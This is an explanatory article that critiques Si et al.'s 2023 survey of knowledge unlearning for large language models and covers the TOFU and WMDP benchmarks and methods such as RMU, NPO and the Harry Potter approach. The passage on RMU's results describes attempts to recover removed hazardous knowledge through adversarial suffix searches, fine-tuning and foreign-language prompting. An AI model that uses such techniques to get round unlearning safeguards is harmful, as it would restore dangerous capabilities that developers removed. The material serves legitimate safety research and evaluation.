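# Si et al.'s 2023 survey of knowledge unlearning for large language models

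## What the survey covers and how it defines unlearning

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, from which it learns grammar and general knowledge, but also material they may later want to remove, such as a private person's address, the text of a copyrighted novel, or instructions for making a weapon. Machine unlearning, a term Cao and Yang coined in 2015, is the study of how to remove such material from a trained model without training a new one. Much of the early work responded to European data protection law, which gives people a "right to be forgotten". Deleting a person's data from a company's files does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

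*Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2023) is a short survey by Nianwen Si and five co-authors at the Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 27 November 2023 and a second version on 8 December. No journal or conference version appears to have followed. The survey defines knowledge unlearning, describes nine methods in three families, lists the datasets that researchers had used for testing, and closes with open problems. The field has since grown a good deal, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 180 papers.

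Si and colleagues give three reasons why older unlearning methods don't suit large language models. Retraining a model with billions of parameters is too expensive, especially if deletion requests keep arriving. Earlier methods were mostly built for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, while a language model writes open-ended text. And many commercial models are available only through an API, which lets users send prompts and receive answers but gives no access to the model's internals. The survey offers little help with this last problem, because eight of its nine methods need that access.

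Jang, Yoon and colleagues coined the term "knowledge unlearning" in their 2022 paper, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Si and colleagues cite that paper and describe its method, yet write a year later that they are introducing the concept for language models "for the first time". They do use the term more broadly. Jang and colleagues meant making a model forget particular strings of text, while Si and colleagues include any knowledge tied to a concept. But broadening an existing term is not the same as introducing it. Just before making this claim, Si and colleagues fairly describe their paper as "among the early works" on the subject.

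### Weights, loss and gradient ascent

The method that Jang and colleagues proposed is still the simplest, and explaining it introduces most of the field's vocabulary. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts them to lower a score called the loss. A language model's loss on a text is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each successive word. A word with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a word with probability 0.0001 adds about 9.2.

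The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training, called gradient descent, takes many small steps in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent instead follows the gradient on a forget set, the texts that the developer wants the model to forget, and each step makes those texts less probable. Since the loss has no upper limit, the procedure has no built-in stopping point, and the damage spreads to the model's other abilities. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls this rapid loss of general ability "catastrophic collapse". Developers therefore usually add a retain set, examples on which the model should behave as it did before.

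Checking that behavior requires measuring how far apart two models' answers are, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is an answer's probability under one model and q is its probability under the other. It is zero when the models give every answer the same probability, and it has no upper limit.

### The two requirements

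Si and colleagues write F(·; θ) for the original model with weights θ, and F(·; θ′) for the unlearned model with new weights θ′. D_f is the forget set, D_r the retain set, and d a distance such as KL divergence. A good unlearning method should then meet two requirements:

- Effectiveness: choose θ′ so that d(F(D_f; θ), F(D_f; θ′)) is as large as possible.
- Locality: choose θ′ so that d(F(D_r; θ), F(D_r; θ′)) is as small as possible.

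In words, the new model should answer very differently on the forget set and almost identically on everything else.

A notation error suggests that the survey's definition came from Chen and Yang's *Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (2023). The sentence under the formulas explains a distance I(·), although the formulas use d. Chen and Yang use I in the corresponding place, for mutual information, and their training objective has the same form: it lowers the KL divergence from the original model on retained data and raises it on forgotten data. (The survey's citation number here refers to Jang and colleagues in the bibliography, but to Chen and Yang's method in the survey's table of methods.) Chen and Yang also include a coefficient that weights retention against forgetting. The survey omits it, so its definition offers no guidance on how much general ability a developer should sacrifice for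 more thorough deletion.

### Three uses

Si and colleagues foresee three uses for unlearning: removing harmful material such as toxic or biased text, removing personal information, and removing copyrighted writing at an author's request. They treat all three as applications of one technique, which later authors have doubted.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) divides the harmful category. It argues that models represent dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for making a bioweapon, differently from a tendency to toxic language, and that the two therefore call for different training objectives for forgetting. On privacy and copyright, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that one cannot delete information from a model as one would delete a row from a database. If a developer removes every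 copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and trains a new image model, that model may still draw something that looks a lot like Spiderman, because it generalizes from the remaining data. Removing data is therefore a separate goal from preventing an output, and a deletion request under privacy law may concern only the data.

### Is deleting easier than teaching?

The survey argues for unlearning partly by comparing it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of making chatbots helpful and polite. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Si and colleagues argue that deleting knowledge is easier than teaching preferences because it doesn't require the expensive examples of good answers that RLHF needs.

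*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument, and its method is one of the nine methods in the survey. Bad answers are easy to collect, since users report them and testers can provoke them. Yao and colleagues say that their method achieved better alignment than RLHF with 2% of the computing time.

Yao and colleagues first ran plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using harmful questions and answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it returned only blank space to some harmful prompts, but its answers to ordinary questions were nonsense too. They then added a retain set of ordinary questions, with a KL term to keep the model's answers to them close to the original ones, and also trained the model to give random,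 unrelated replies to the harmful prompts. With these changes, the rate of harmful replies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 54% to 1% on the prompts used for unlearning. Across the models they tested, the replies to harmful prompts were mostly blanks or gibberish.

The paper acknowledges that nonsense is the best one can expect without examples of good answers, and defends this as the right priority for a developer on a tight budget. This position is reasonable but weaker than the survey's. "No positive examples" means no good answers to the harmful prompts; the method still needs ordinary examples. A chatbot that prints white space is also not equivalent to one that politely declines. The evidence supports little more than the claim that stopping an answer takes fewer resources than teaching a better one. *Negative Preference Optimization* has since made the contrast with RLHF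 less clear by adapting preference training to use only bad examples.

The survey distinguishes unlearning from model editing on similar grounds. Model editing replaces an old answer with a new one, while unlearning removes the old answer without replacing it. In the survey's example of editing, ChatGPT names Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, and the edit changes the answer to Rishi Sunak.

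### Far from the original, or close to a model that never had the data

Si and colleagues say that unlearning for large language models has goals consistent with those of classical machine unlearning. The only differences they draw are that the models are much larger and write text instead of choosing labels. But their definition departs from the classical goal in a way they never discuss. Classical work measures success against a reference model retrained in the same way but without the forget set. The survey's definition uses the original model for comparison instead, and treats a larger difference from it as better, even though two of the nine methods the survey describes are designed to imitate a retrained model.

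A toy case shows how much this matters. A question has two possible answers, one of them secret. The original model gives the secret answer a probability of 0.9. The reference model, retrained without the data, gives it 0.1, because it will still sometimes produce the secret answer by chance. Two unlearning methods produce models A and B.

| Model | Probability of the secret answer | KL divergence from the original | KL divergence from the retrained reference |
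|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Retrained reference | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Unlearned model A | 0.0001 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Unlearned model B | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0 |

A scores much better than B on the survey's objective, even though B meets the retraining standard perfectly and A overshoots it. A model that gave the secret answer a probability of one in a million would score better still, at 12.1. Overshooting can also defeat the purpose of unlearning. If a model gives one particular answer a much lower probability than an uninformed guesser would, anyone who notices has a clue that the model once contained that answer.

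Chen and Yang's experiment is an example of this. They trained T5-base, a Google language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, then had it forget 0.5% of its training reviews. The original model labeled all of those reviews correctly. A model retrained without them got 92.5% right, close to its 92.8% on a separate test set, as expected for reviews it had never seen. Chen and Yang's method reduced accuracy on the forgotten reviews to 65.7%, where random guessing would get about 50%. Their table marks lower accuracy as better, but the method left the model worse at labeling those reviews than if it had never trained on them.

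Jang and colleagues had avoided the problem by setting a threshold. They counted a text as forgotten once the model could reproduce it no better than it could, on average, reproduce texts outside its training data. A and B would both pass such a test, and it would not rank A above B.

### The dispute over the word

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for the retraining standard. By their definition, a procedure unlearns a forget set if it produces models statistically close to those that retraining without that set would produce. They compare distributions of models because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with slightly different weights. Methods with other aims should have other names, such as suppression, editing and refusal. At least four of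 the survey's nine methods would no longer count as unlearning. Gradient ascent would be called suppression, and a method that makes a model forget Harry Potter by training it towards generic substitutes would be called editing.

Yoon and colleagues' best argument is about skills. A company might train its model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission and later have to make the model unlearn it. If the model then refuses those exact problems, it will appear to have forgotten them, even though it keeps any general mathematical skill it gained from them. Only a comparison with a model trained without the data can reveal this. The researchers therefore sort the field's tests by whether the tests include that comparison. The TOFU benchmark does, as designed, but WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, does not.

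If nobody is going to retrain a frontier model just to check a deletion, Yoon and colleagues say, researchers can name a substitute reference or make a weaker claim. A retrained model may also still know the answer because the same fact appears elsewhere in the training data. In that case, they say, the unlearned model should know it too.

That reply is consistent, but it is of little use to a developer who wants a model that cannot help with a nerve agent. The developer does not care which documents taught the model and could not list them all. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) covers this case by defining unlearning to include removing capabilities as well as the influence of data. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues go further. They call the retraining standard "untraining" and reserve "unlearning"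 for removing a whole concept, of which the forget set is only a sample. Ideally, the result would match a model trained without any example of the concept, though they admit that in practice nobody may be able to specify all the examples.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Yoon and colleagues accept that controlling a model's behavior is worthwhile, and would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors qualified it and tested their claims. Both camps also define their goal by comparison with a model that never had the material, but the survey does not. Like the classical definition, it specifies the forget set as an exact part of the training data, but it then scores success in a way that makes sense mainly where no exact set exists. If a person asks a company to erase the influence of particular emails, retraining would have produced model B, but the survey's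 formula gives model A the better score. Model A is safer in the nerve agent case, but even there a developer needs the probability to be low enough, which is a much weaker requirement than making it as low as possible.

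## How forgetting was tested, before and after TOFU and WMDP

Under any definition of unlearning, someone has to check whether the model has forgotten anything. When Si and colleagues wrote their survey, researchers had no shared test for this, and each team borrowed datasets built for other purposes.

### The survey's borrowed datasets

Si and colleagues sort these datasets into classification and generation tasks, and their table lists an application for each. Four of the eight entries concern privacy, including a sample of emails from the energy company Enron. Two concern harmful content, one concerns copyright (the Harry Potter novels), and one concerns hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods with confidence. The table covers only six of the survey's nine methods. For the IMDB film reviews, the text lists 25,000 training reviews, but the table lists 20,000 for training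 and 2,000 for development.

Three of the datasets show how the tests worked. IMDB consists of film reviews labeled positive or negative. Testers picked a film or person at random, and the model had to forget every training review about that film or person. SAMSum consists of short dialogues with summaries. Testers picked one speaker, and the model had to forget every dialogue with information about that speaker. Civil Comments consists of public comments from news sites, scored for toxicity. Researchers trained a model on highly toxic comments, applied their unlearning method, and then checked whether the model had become less toxic and could still write normally.

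These tests can't show whether knowledge is gone. To label a film review, a model only has to read the review in the prompt and recognize praise. It doesn't need to remember the review or know anything about the film, which is why Chen and Yang's retrained model could label most of the deleted reviews correctly. Summarizing a dialogue is similar, since the dialogue is also in the prompt. A language model may also know a famous film from many other sources it read before it was trained on film reviews. Civil Comments tests a manner of writing rather than knowledge of a particular subject.

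The variety of tests also makes the methods impossible to compare. Civil Comments is the only dataset in the table that more than one method used, and both of those are parameter-merging methods. Si and colleagues report no scores for any method, so a reader cannot learn from the survey which one works best.

### TOFU: authors who never existed

Two months later, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced the first widely used remedy, *TOFU*, which deals with the problem of other sources by inventing the knowledge to be forgotten. They had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget its contents. For somebody like Harry Potter, they argue, it is hard to say what forgetting would mean.

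TOFU used GPT-4 to write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. In a first attempt with a simple prompt, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, especially 1975, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". Another language model might guess such details without having learned them. So the researchers fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

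They then fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 questions and answers. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model. To check that the models had learned the material, they used ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Llama's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98, and Phi's from 0.44 to 0.87.

The model must then unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), at increasing levels of difficulty. The computing time may grow only in proportion to the number of examples to forget, which rules out retraining. For comparison, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on everything except the forget set, which gives them the retrained reference model that classical unlearning calls for. This is practical because the fine-tuning data is tiny. However, it makes the benchmark less realistic,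 since it covers only knowledge from brief fine-tuning and none from the enormous pretraining corpus. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and chose it deliberately.

They question each unlearned model on four sets of facts, at growing distance from the target:

- the forget set, about the authors the model should forget;
- the retain set, about the other invented authors;
- real authors;
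- general facts about the world.

### The truth ratio and forget quality

A model that replies "I don't know" may be ignorant, or it may have learned to keep quiet. To tell these apart, Maini and colleagues look at the probabilities the model gives to answers it doesn't produce. Their truth ratio for a question is

R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) ÷ P(right answer, paraphrased)^(1/length)

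Length is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. For example, a three-token answer with a total probability of 0.125 counts as 0.5, the cube root of 0.125. The right answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase and five wrong answers in the same format.

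One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is that she writes romance. Suppose the five wrong answers have length-adjusted probabilities of 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, which average 0.10, and the paraphrased right answer has 0.50. Then R is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2, and the model clearly knows her genre. If unlearning only teaches the model to say "I don't know", and the right answer stays five times as probable as the average wrong one, R is still 0.2. If the right answer falls to 0.125 and the wrong answers stay the same, R rises to 0.8. A model that had never heard of Montenegro should score near 1, but the exact figure depends on how plausible the wrong answers sound. The benchmark therefore needs a reference model to determine what value R should have.

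Maini and colleagues compute R for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model. They then compare the two collections of ratios with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each collection, one can draw a curve showing what share of the ratios falls below any given value. The test takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves, D, and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. With n questions, their formula works out at

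p ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²), with a maximum of 1

This p-value is the forget quality. A high value is good because it means the test found no clear difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the authors. The usual threshold is 0.05. As a check, the researchers compared reference models trained on slightly different shares of the data, and got values between 0.77 and 0.99 on forget-set questions. A Llama model trained on all 200 authors, without unlearning, scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ against the 20-author reference.

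One weakness of forget quality is that it depends on the number of questions as well as the gap between the two models. With two authors there are 40 questions, and a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4, which passes easily. With 20 authors there are 400 questions, and the same gap gives about 0.0000002, which fails. A method can therefore fail on the larger set even if it has forgotten just as thoroughly, so scores for different numbers of authors are not comparable. A high p-value also doesn't prove that the two models are the same, because there may have been too few questions to reveal a difference.

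### Model utility and the 2024 baselines

A model that writes gibberish can also score well on forget quality. It gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios may resemble those of the reference model. Maini and colleagues therefore pair forget quality with model utility, computed on the three sets the model should still know. For each set, they measure the probability of the right answer, the ROUGE score, and 1 − R (or zero if R is above 1). They combine the nine numbers with a harmonic mean, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low number sharply lowers the result. If eight of the numbers are 0.8 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71, but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

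They tried four simple methods:

- gradient ascent on the forget set alone;
- gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set;
- KL minimization, which adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers on the retain set;
- preference optimization, which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with one of 100 versions of "I do not know", alongside ordinary training on the retain set.

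All four methods failed. With two authors to forget, utility held up fairly well, but forget quality never rose above 0.001 for Phi or 0.01 for Llama, even though the test is most lenient on a forget set this small. Training for twice as long did not raise Phi's forget quality above 0.05. With 10 or 20 authors, some runs did reach high forget quality, but by then the models were useless. After two passes over the forget set, one Llama model ended its answer to a question about an author's next career move with "running running running".

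The damage was also greater for knowledge closer to what was forgotten. When Llama was trained to forget ten authors by gradient difference, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply and its answers about real authors somewhat less, while its general knowledge hardly changed. The survey's locality requirement treats everything outside the forget set alike, regardless of distance. These results suggest that a retain set of remote facts would have missed most of the harm.

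TOFU's results date from January 2024 and cover basic methods on small models. But they showed that a good score on either forgetting or model utility means little without the other, which nobody could have learned from the datasets in the survey.

### WMDP: a proxy for dangerous knowledge

TOFU's design suits a request to delete a person's data. It is less useful to a developer who worries that a model could help someone build a weapon, because that knowledge isn't confined to 20 question-and-answer pairs. In March 2024, a large group led by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released a test for this case, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The questions cost more than $200,000 to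 produce.

Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack, then wrote WMDP's questions about the knowledge involved. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. Because publishing the questions could help attackers, experts also flagged anything they considered sensitive, and the team removed it. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls.

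The remaining questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous material, lies close to it or forms a component of it, but deliberately exclude that material itself. Li and colleagues hoped that a model which loses this surrounding knowledge will lose the dangerous part too. To test this, they used 122 biology questions that they had withdrawn during the filtering as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is encouraging, but the test covers only biology, one model and one unlearning method, and with 122 questions the margin of error is several percentage points.

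A model that fails the multiple-choice questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Passing is weaker evidence that a model could help, because it may still be unable to put the facts together into a plan. A multiple-choice test also doesn't show how a model would behave over a long conversation.

WMDP has no retrained reference model. Dangerous facts overlap with ordinary biology and computer science, so nobody could say exactly which documents to leave out of the retraining. Li and colleagues instead use representative research papers and GitHub passages as the forget set. They exclude the WMDP questions from this set because they want a method that can remove a whole field of knowledge using only a limited sample of it.

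WMDP compares a model's score with random guessing instead of with a reference model. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25%. This is a cruder target than TOFU's, because a model that had never read a dangerous paper might still work out some of the answers from general biology and score above 25%. But it avoids the survey's mistake of rewarding ever greater distance from the original model, since a score far below 25% would count as overshooting.

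### How RMU works

Li and colleagues released the benchmark together with a new method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. RMU trains on these activations rather than on the model's answers. It scrambles them partway up the stack when the text is hazardous, so that the later layers receive no usable input.

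Before training, the developer chooses one layer and draws a random direction u, a list of numbers with total length 1, which then stays fixed. A number c sets how far to push. The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and the point c × u, averaged over tokens:

L_forget = average of ‖new activations − c × u‖²

The retain loss uses ordinary text, and compares the model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original:

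L_retain = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

Training minimizes L_forget + α × L_retain, where α sets the weight given to preserving everything else. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

An example with two activations per token shows the balance, though real models have thousands. Let u be (0.6, 0.8), which makes the target (3.9, 5.2). If a hazardous token has activations (1, −1), its squared distance from the target is 2.9² + 6.2², or about 47, and training reduces this by moving the activations towards the target. If this also shifts an ordinary token's activations by 0.1 in each coordinate, the squared distance is only 0.02, but multiplied by 1,200 it adds 24 to the loss. Training can therefore change the activations on hazardous text a lot only if it barely changes those on ordinary text.

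The direction in which RMU steers activations seems not to matter. The version in the benchmark's first release steered them towards those of a supposed novice in the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, and replaced the novice direction with a random one without losing performance. They also found they needed to change the weights of only three layers, which saves memory but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They concede that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than it removes it.

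### RMU's original results

Li and colleagues measured the side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 school, university and professional subjects. They used RMU to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge but not the chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. The scores below are percentages from the 2024 paper.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
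|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU removed more than 80% of each model's above-chance biology score and lowered its MMLU score by one or two points. Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, which is good evidence that the method had not simply damaged the model's ability to answer this kind of question. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) later got a similar result on Gemma-2-2B in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, with RMU reducing the WMDP biology score from 58.6% to 31.5%.

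For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran Yao and colleagues' method, one of the nine methods in the survey, on Zephyr. It reduced the biology score only to 59.5% and lowered MMLU to 44.7%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the method was designed for harmful questions and answers but was applied here to fragments of papers and code. Still, the survey could not report direct comparisons of this kind.

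The MMLU average hides serious losses in some subjects. Zephyr's score on the virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security. These are introductory subjects that a nursing student or a network administrator might ask about. The cause is probably the retain set, which consisted of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also assembled safe biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because training on closely related texts tended to restore what the model had just unlearned. Khoriaty and colleagues reported no loss of general knowledge in their RMU model, but they did not test virology.

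Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge in several ways. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers off the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though they tried just one prompt in each field. However, when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. They regard this as outside the method's purpose because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before release, but that doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

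### Matching a model, or losing a capability

The two benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same model. Suppose a publisher demands that a company remove one virology textbook, and the company retrains its model from scratch without it. The result is perfect by TOFU's standard, since a model retrained this way is TOFU's reference. Its WMDP score may not change, because other books contain the same facts.

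RMU, in contrast, removes too much knowledge from Zephyr. The unlearned model scores close to chance on WMDP, but it also does no better than chance on introductory virology questions. A model never trained on the hazardous papers would still have learned some introductory virology. If anyone could afford to train that reference model, a test like TOFU's would probably distinguish the two easily.

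## The three families of methods and how they have fared

Si and colleagues sort their nine methods into three families by what a developer does to the model. In parameter optimization, the developer trains the weights further or edits parts of the model directly. In parameter merging, the developer adds and subtracts weights from earlier training runs. In-context unlearning leaves the weights unchanged and uses examples in the prompt. The table uses the survey's abbreviations. None of the models has more than 7 billion parameters.

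| Family | Method | How it unlearns | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter optimization | KGA | Matches the gap between models trained on different data | DistilBERT, BART and a third small model |
| | KUL | Gradient ascent | GPT-Neo, up to 2.7B |
| | EUL | Adds and trains unlearning layers | T5, up to 3B |
| | LLMU | Gradient ascent, random replies and a retain set | OPT, up to 2.7B; Llama 2 7B |
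| | DEPN | Switches off selected neurons | BERT-base |
| | AU | Trains the model towards generic substitutes | Llama 2 7B, Phi-1.5 |
| Parameter merging | TV | Subtracts a "task vector" | CLIP, GPT-2 |
| | CPEM | Reverses a small add-on module | GPT-2 Large |
| In-context unlearning | ICUL | Puts mislabeled examples in the prompt | Bloom, up to 1.1B |

The survey also lists OPT under KUL, but Jang and colleagues used OPT only for comparison and unlearned nothing from it.

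### Gradient ascent and its repair

KUL is the gradient ascent method of Jang and colleagues. They took 200-token passages that GPT-Neo had seen in training and that are fairly easy to extract, and raised the loss on 32 of them at a time. They stopped once the model reproduced the passages no better than unseen text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the share of the passages' tokens predicted correctly from the preceding text fell from 93.4% to 31.0%, while the average score on nine benchmarks hardly moved, from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, fared much worse. Its benchmark average fell from 43.4% to 39.9%, and its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

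Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models unlearn better, but when they tried to remove 128 passages at once, all three models were substantially damaged, including the largest. Removing the same passages in four batches of 32 did almost no harm. The damage also depended on the content: unlearning eight passages of Enron emails lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's benchmark score by 0.4 points, while unlearning eight passages from patents lowered it by 4.5.

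(Si and colleagues write that the method updates "a small number of model parameters". Jang and colleagues wrote of "a few parameter updates", which means few training steps, not few weights.)

Gradient ascent works only if it is stopped in time, because its push on each token grows stronger as the token is unlearned. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If a token has probability p, gradient ascent lowers its logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.9999 when p is 0.0001, so the weights keep changing long after the token has been unlearned.

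*Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO) replaces this objective with one that has a floor:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (p_new/p_old)^β)

Here p_new is the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, p_old is the probability under the original model, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. As p_new approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. Each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight:

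w = 2 × p_new^β / (p_new^β + p_old^β)

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1. It falls to 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less probable, and to 0.002 when a thousand times less probable. Examples the model has already forgotten therefore have almost no effect on training. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, the paper proves that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

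On TOFU, with Llama-2-7B and 20 authors to forget, NPO combined with training on the retain set was the only method to pass the 0.05 threshold for forget quality while keeping most of the model's utility. With a heavier weight on the retain set, it could forget 90% of the authors and still score above 0.55 on utility. Increasing the retain weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. The paper's explanation is that the retain set preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as a model never trained on the author would.

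These experiments also count against the survey's definition of effectiveness. On the forget set, the KL divergence from the original model grew very large under gradient ascent, but settled at a moderate level under NPO, which also forgot better. The paper concludes that a larger divergence is not necessarily better, and names Chen and Yang's method as one that wrongly maximizes it.

NPO slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested it without a retain set on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Model utility fell almost to zero when the model had to forget 10 or 20 authors.

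### The Harry Potter method

The method the survey calls AU is an alternative to gradient ascent. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) wanted to make Llama 2 forget the novels, and they used two unfinished sentences to explain why gradient ascent would not work. In the first, Harry meets someone and says "Hello. My name is". Completing it requires only ordinary English, so penalizing the model for the right answer would make it unlearn what "my name is" means. The second begins "Harry Potter's two best friends are", which does require knowledge of the books to complete. But if gradient ascent eventually makes "Ron" improbable, the model will just output "Hermione" instead.

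Si and colleagues swap the roles of the two sentences. They say the first tests knowledge of Harry Potter and the second tests language understanding, so a successfully unlearned model should fail the first and complete the second correctly. In their table, they also describe AU as using a reversed loss, which is the approach Eldan and Russinovich rejected.

Eldan and Russinovich instead ask what a model that had never read the books would say next, and train the model to say that. They estimate the answer in two ways. For the first, they train a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" model brings up Harry Potter at the slightest excuse, so any token whose logit rises in it probably belongs to the books. They then compute

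v_generic = v_baseline − α × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

where each v is a list of logits, one for every possible next token, α is 5, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the original model is completing the sentence about best friends and gives "Ron" a logit of 10, "Hermione" 9 and "Sarah" 7, while the reinforced model gives them 11, 9.8 and 6.5. The generic logits are then 5, 5 and 7, and "Sarah" wins.

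This fails when the original model already gives "Ron" such a high probability that further training barely raises the logit. So they also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases peculiar to the books, with a generic substitute for each. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch became "Skyball". They put the substitutes into the text, recorded what the original model predicted next, and used these predictions in place of v_baseline in the formula. They then trained the model on the original text with the generic predictions as the right answers. It learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would a sentence about any schoolboy.

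The method uses both the formula and word replacement throughout and needs both, although the survey presents word replacement as a fallback for certain cases. The formula alone failed to make the model forget even who Harry's best friends were. Word replacement alone could make the model forget as much as the full method did, but it lowered benchmark scores more.

After about one GPU-hour of training, the model's score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and its results on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. A few traces survived, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that cleverer questioning would find more, and published the model so that others could try. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model that had unlearned Harry Potter still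 described him when asked in Russian. Eldan and Russinovich also doubted that the method would carry over easily to non-fiction, which has fewer invented names to replace and more abstract ideas.

### The other four parameter-optimization methods

KGA (knowledge gap alignment) uses extra data that the original model was not trained on. It measures how much the original model's predictions on that data differ from those of a model trained on it. It then adjusts the target model until its predictions on the forget set differ by the same amount from those of a model trained on that set. Si and colleagues object that this requires training all the weights, which is impractical for a large model.

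EUL, Chen and Yang's method, freezes the model and trains a set of small extra layers inside it for each deletion request. A developer can later fuse these sets together. The survey's table lists LLMU, Yao and colleagues' method, only as "gradient ascent" and leaves out its other two parts. DEPN looks for the neurons that contribute most to a private detail, such as a phone number, and sets their activations to zero.

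### Parameter merging

Merging began with a simple piece of arithmetic. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the original model and 2.5 after fine-tuning on toxic comments. The task vector for that weight is the difference, 0.5. Adding it to the original weight makes the model more toxic, and subtracting it gives 1.5, which should make the model less toxic than the original. The survey prints the task vector formula with a stray minus sign, as −θ_ft − θ_pre, which would make the task vector −4.5 and the unlearned weight 6.5.

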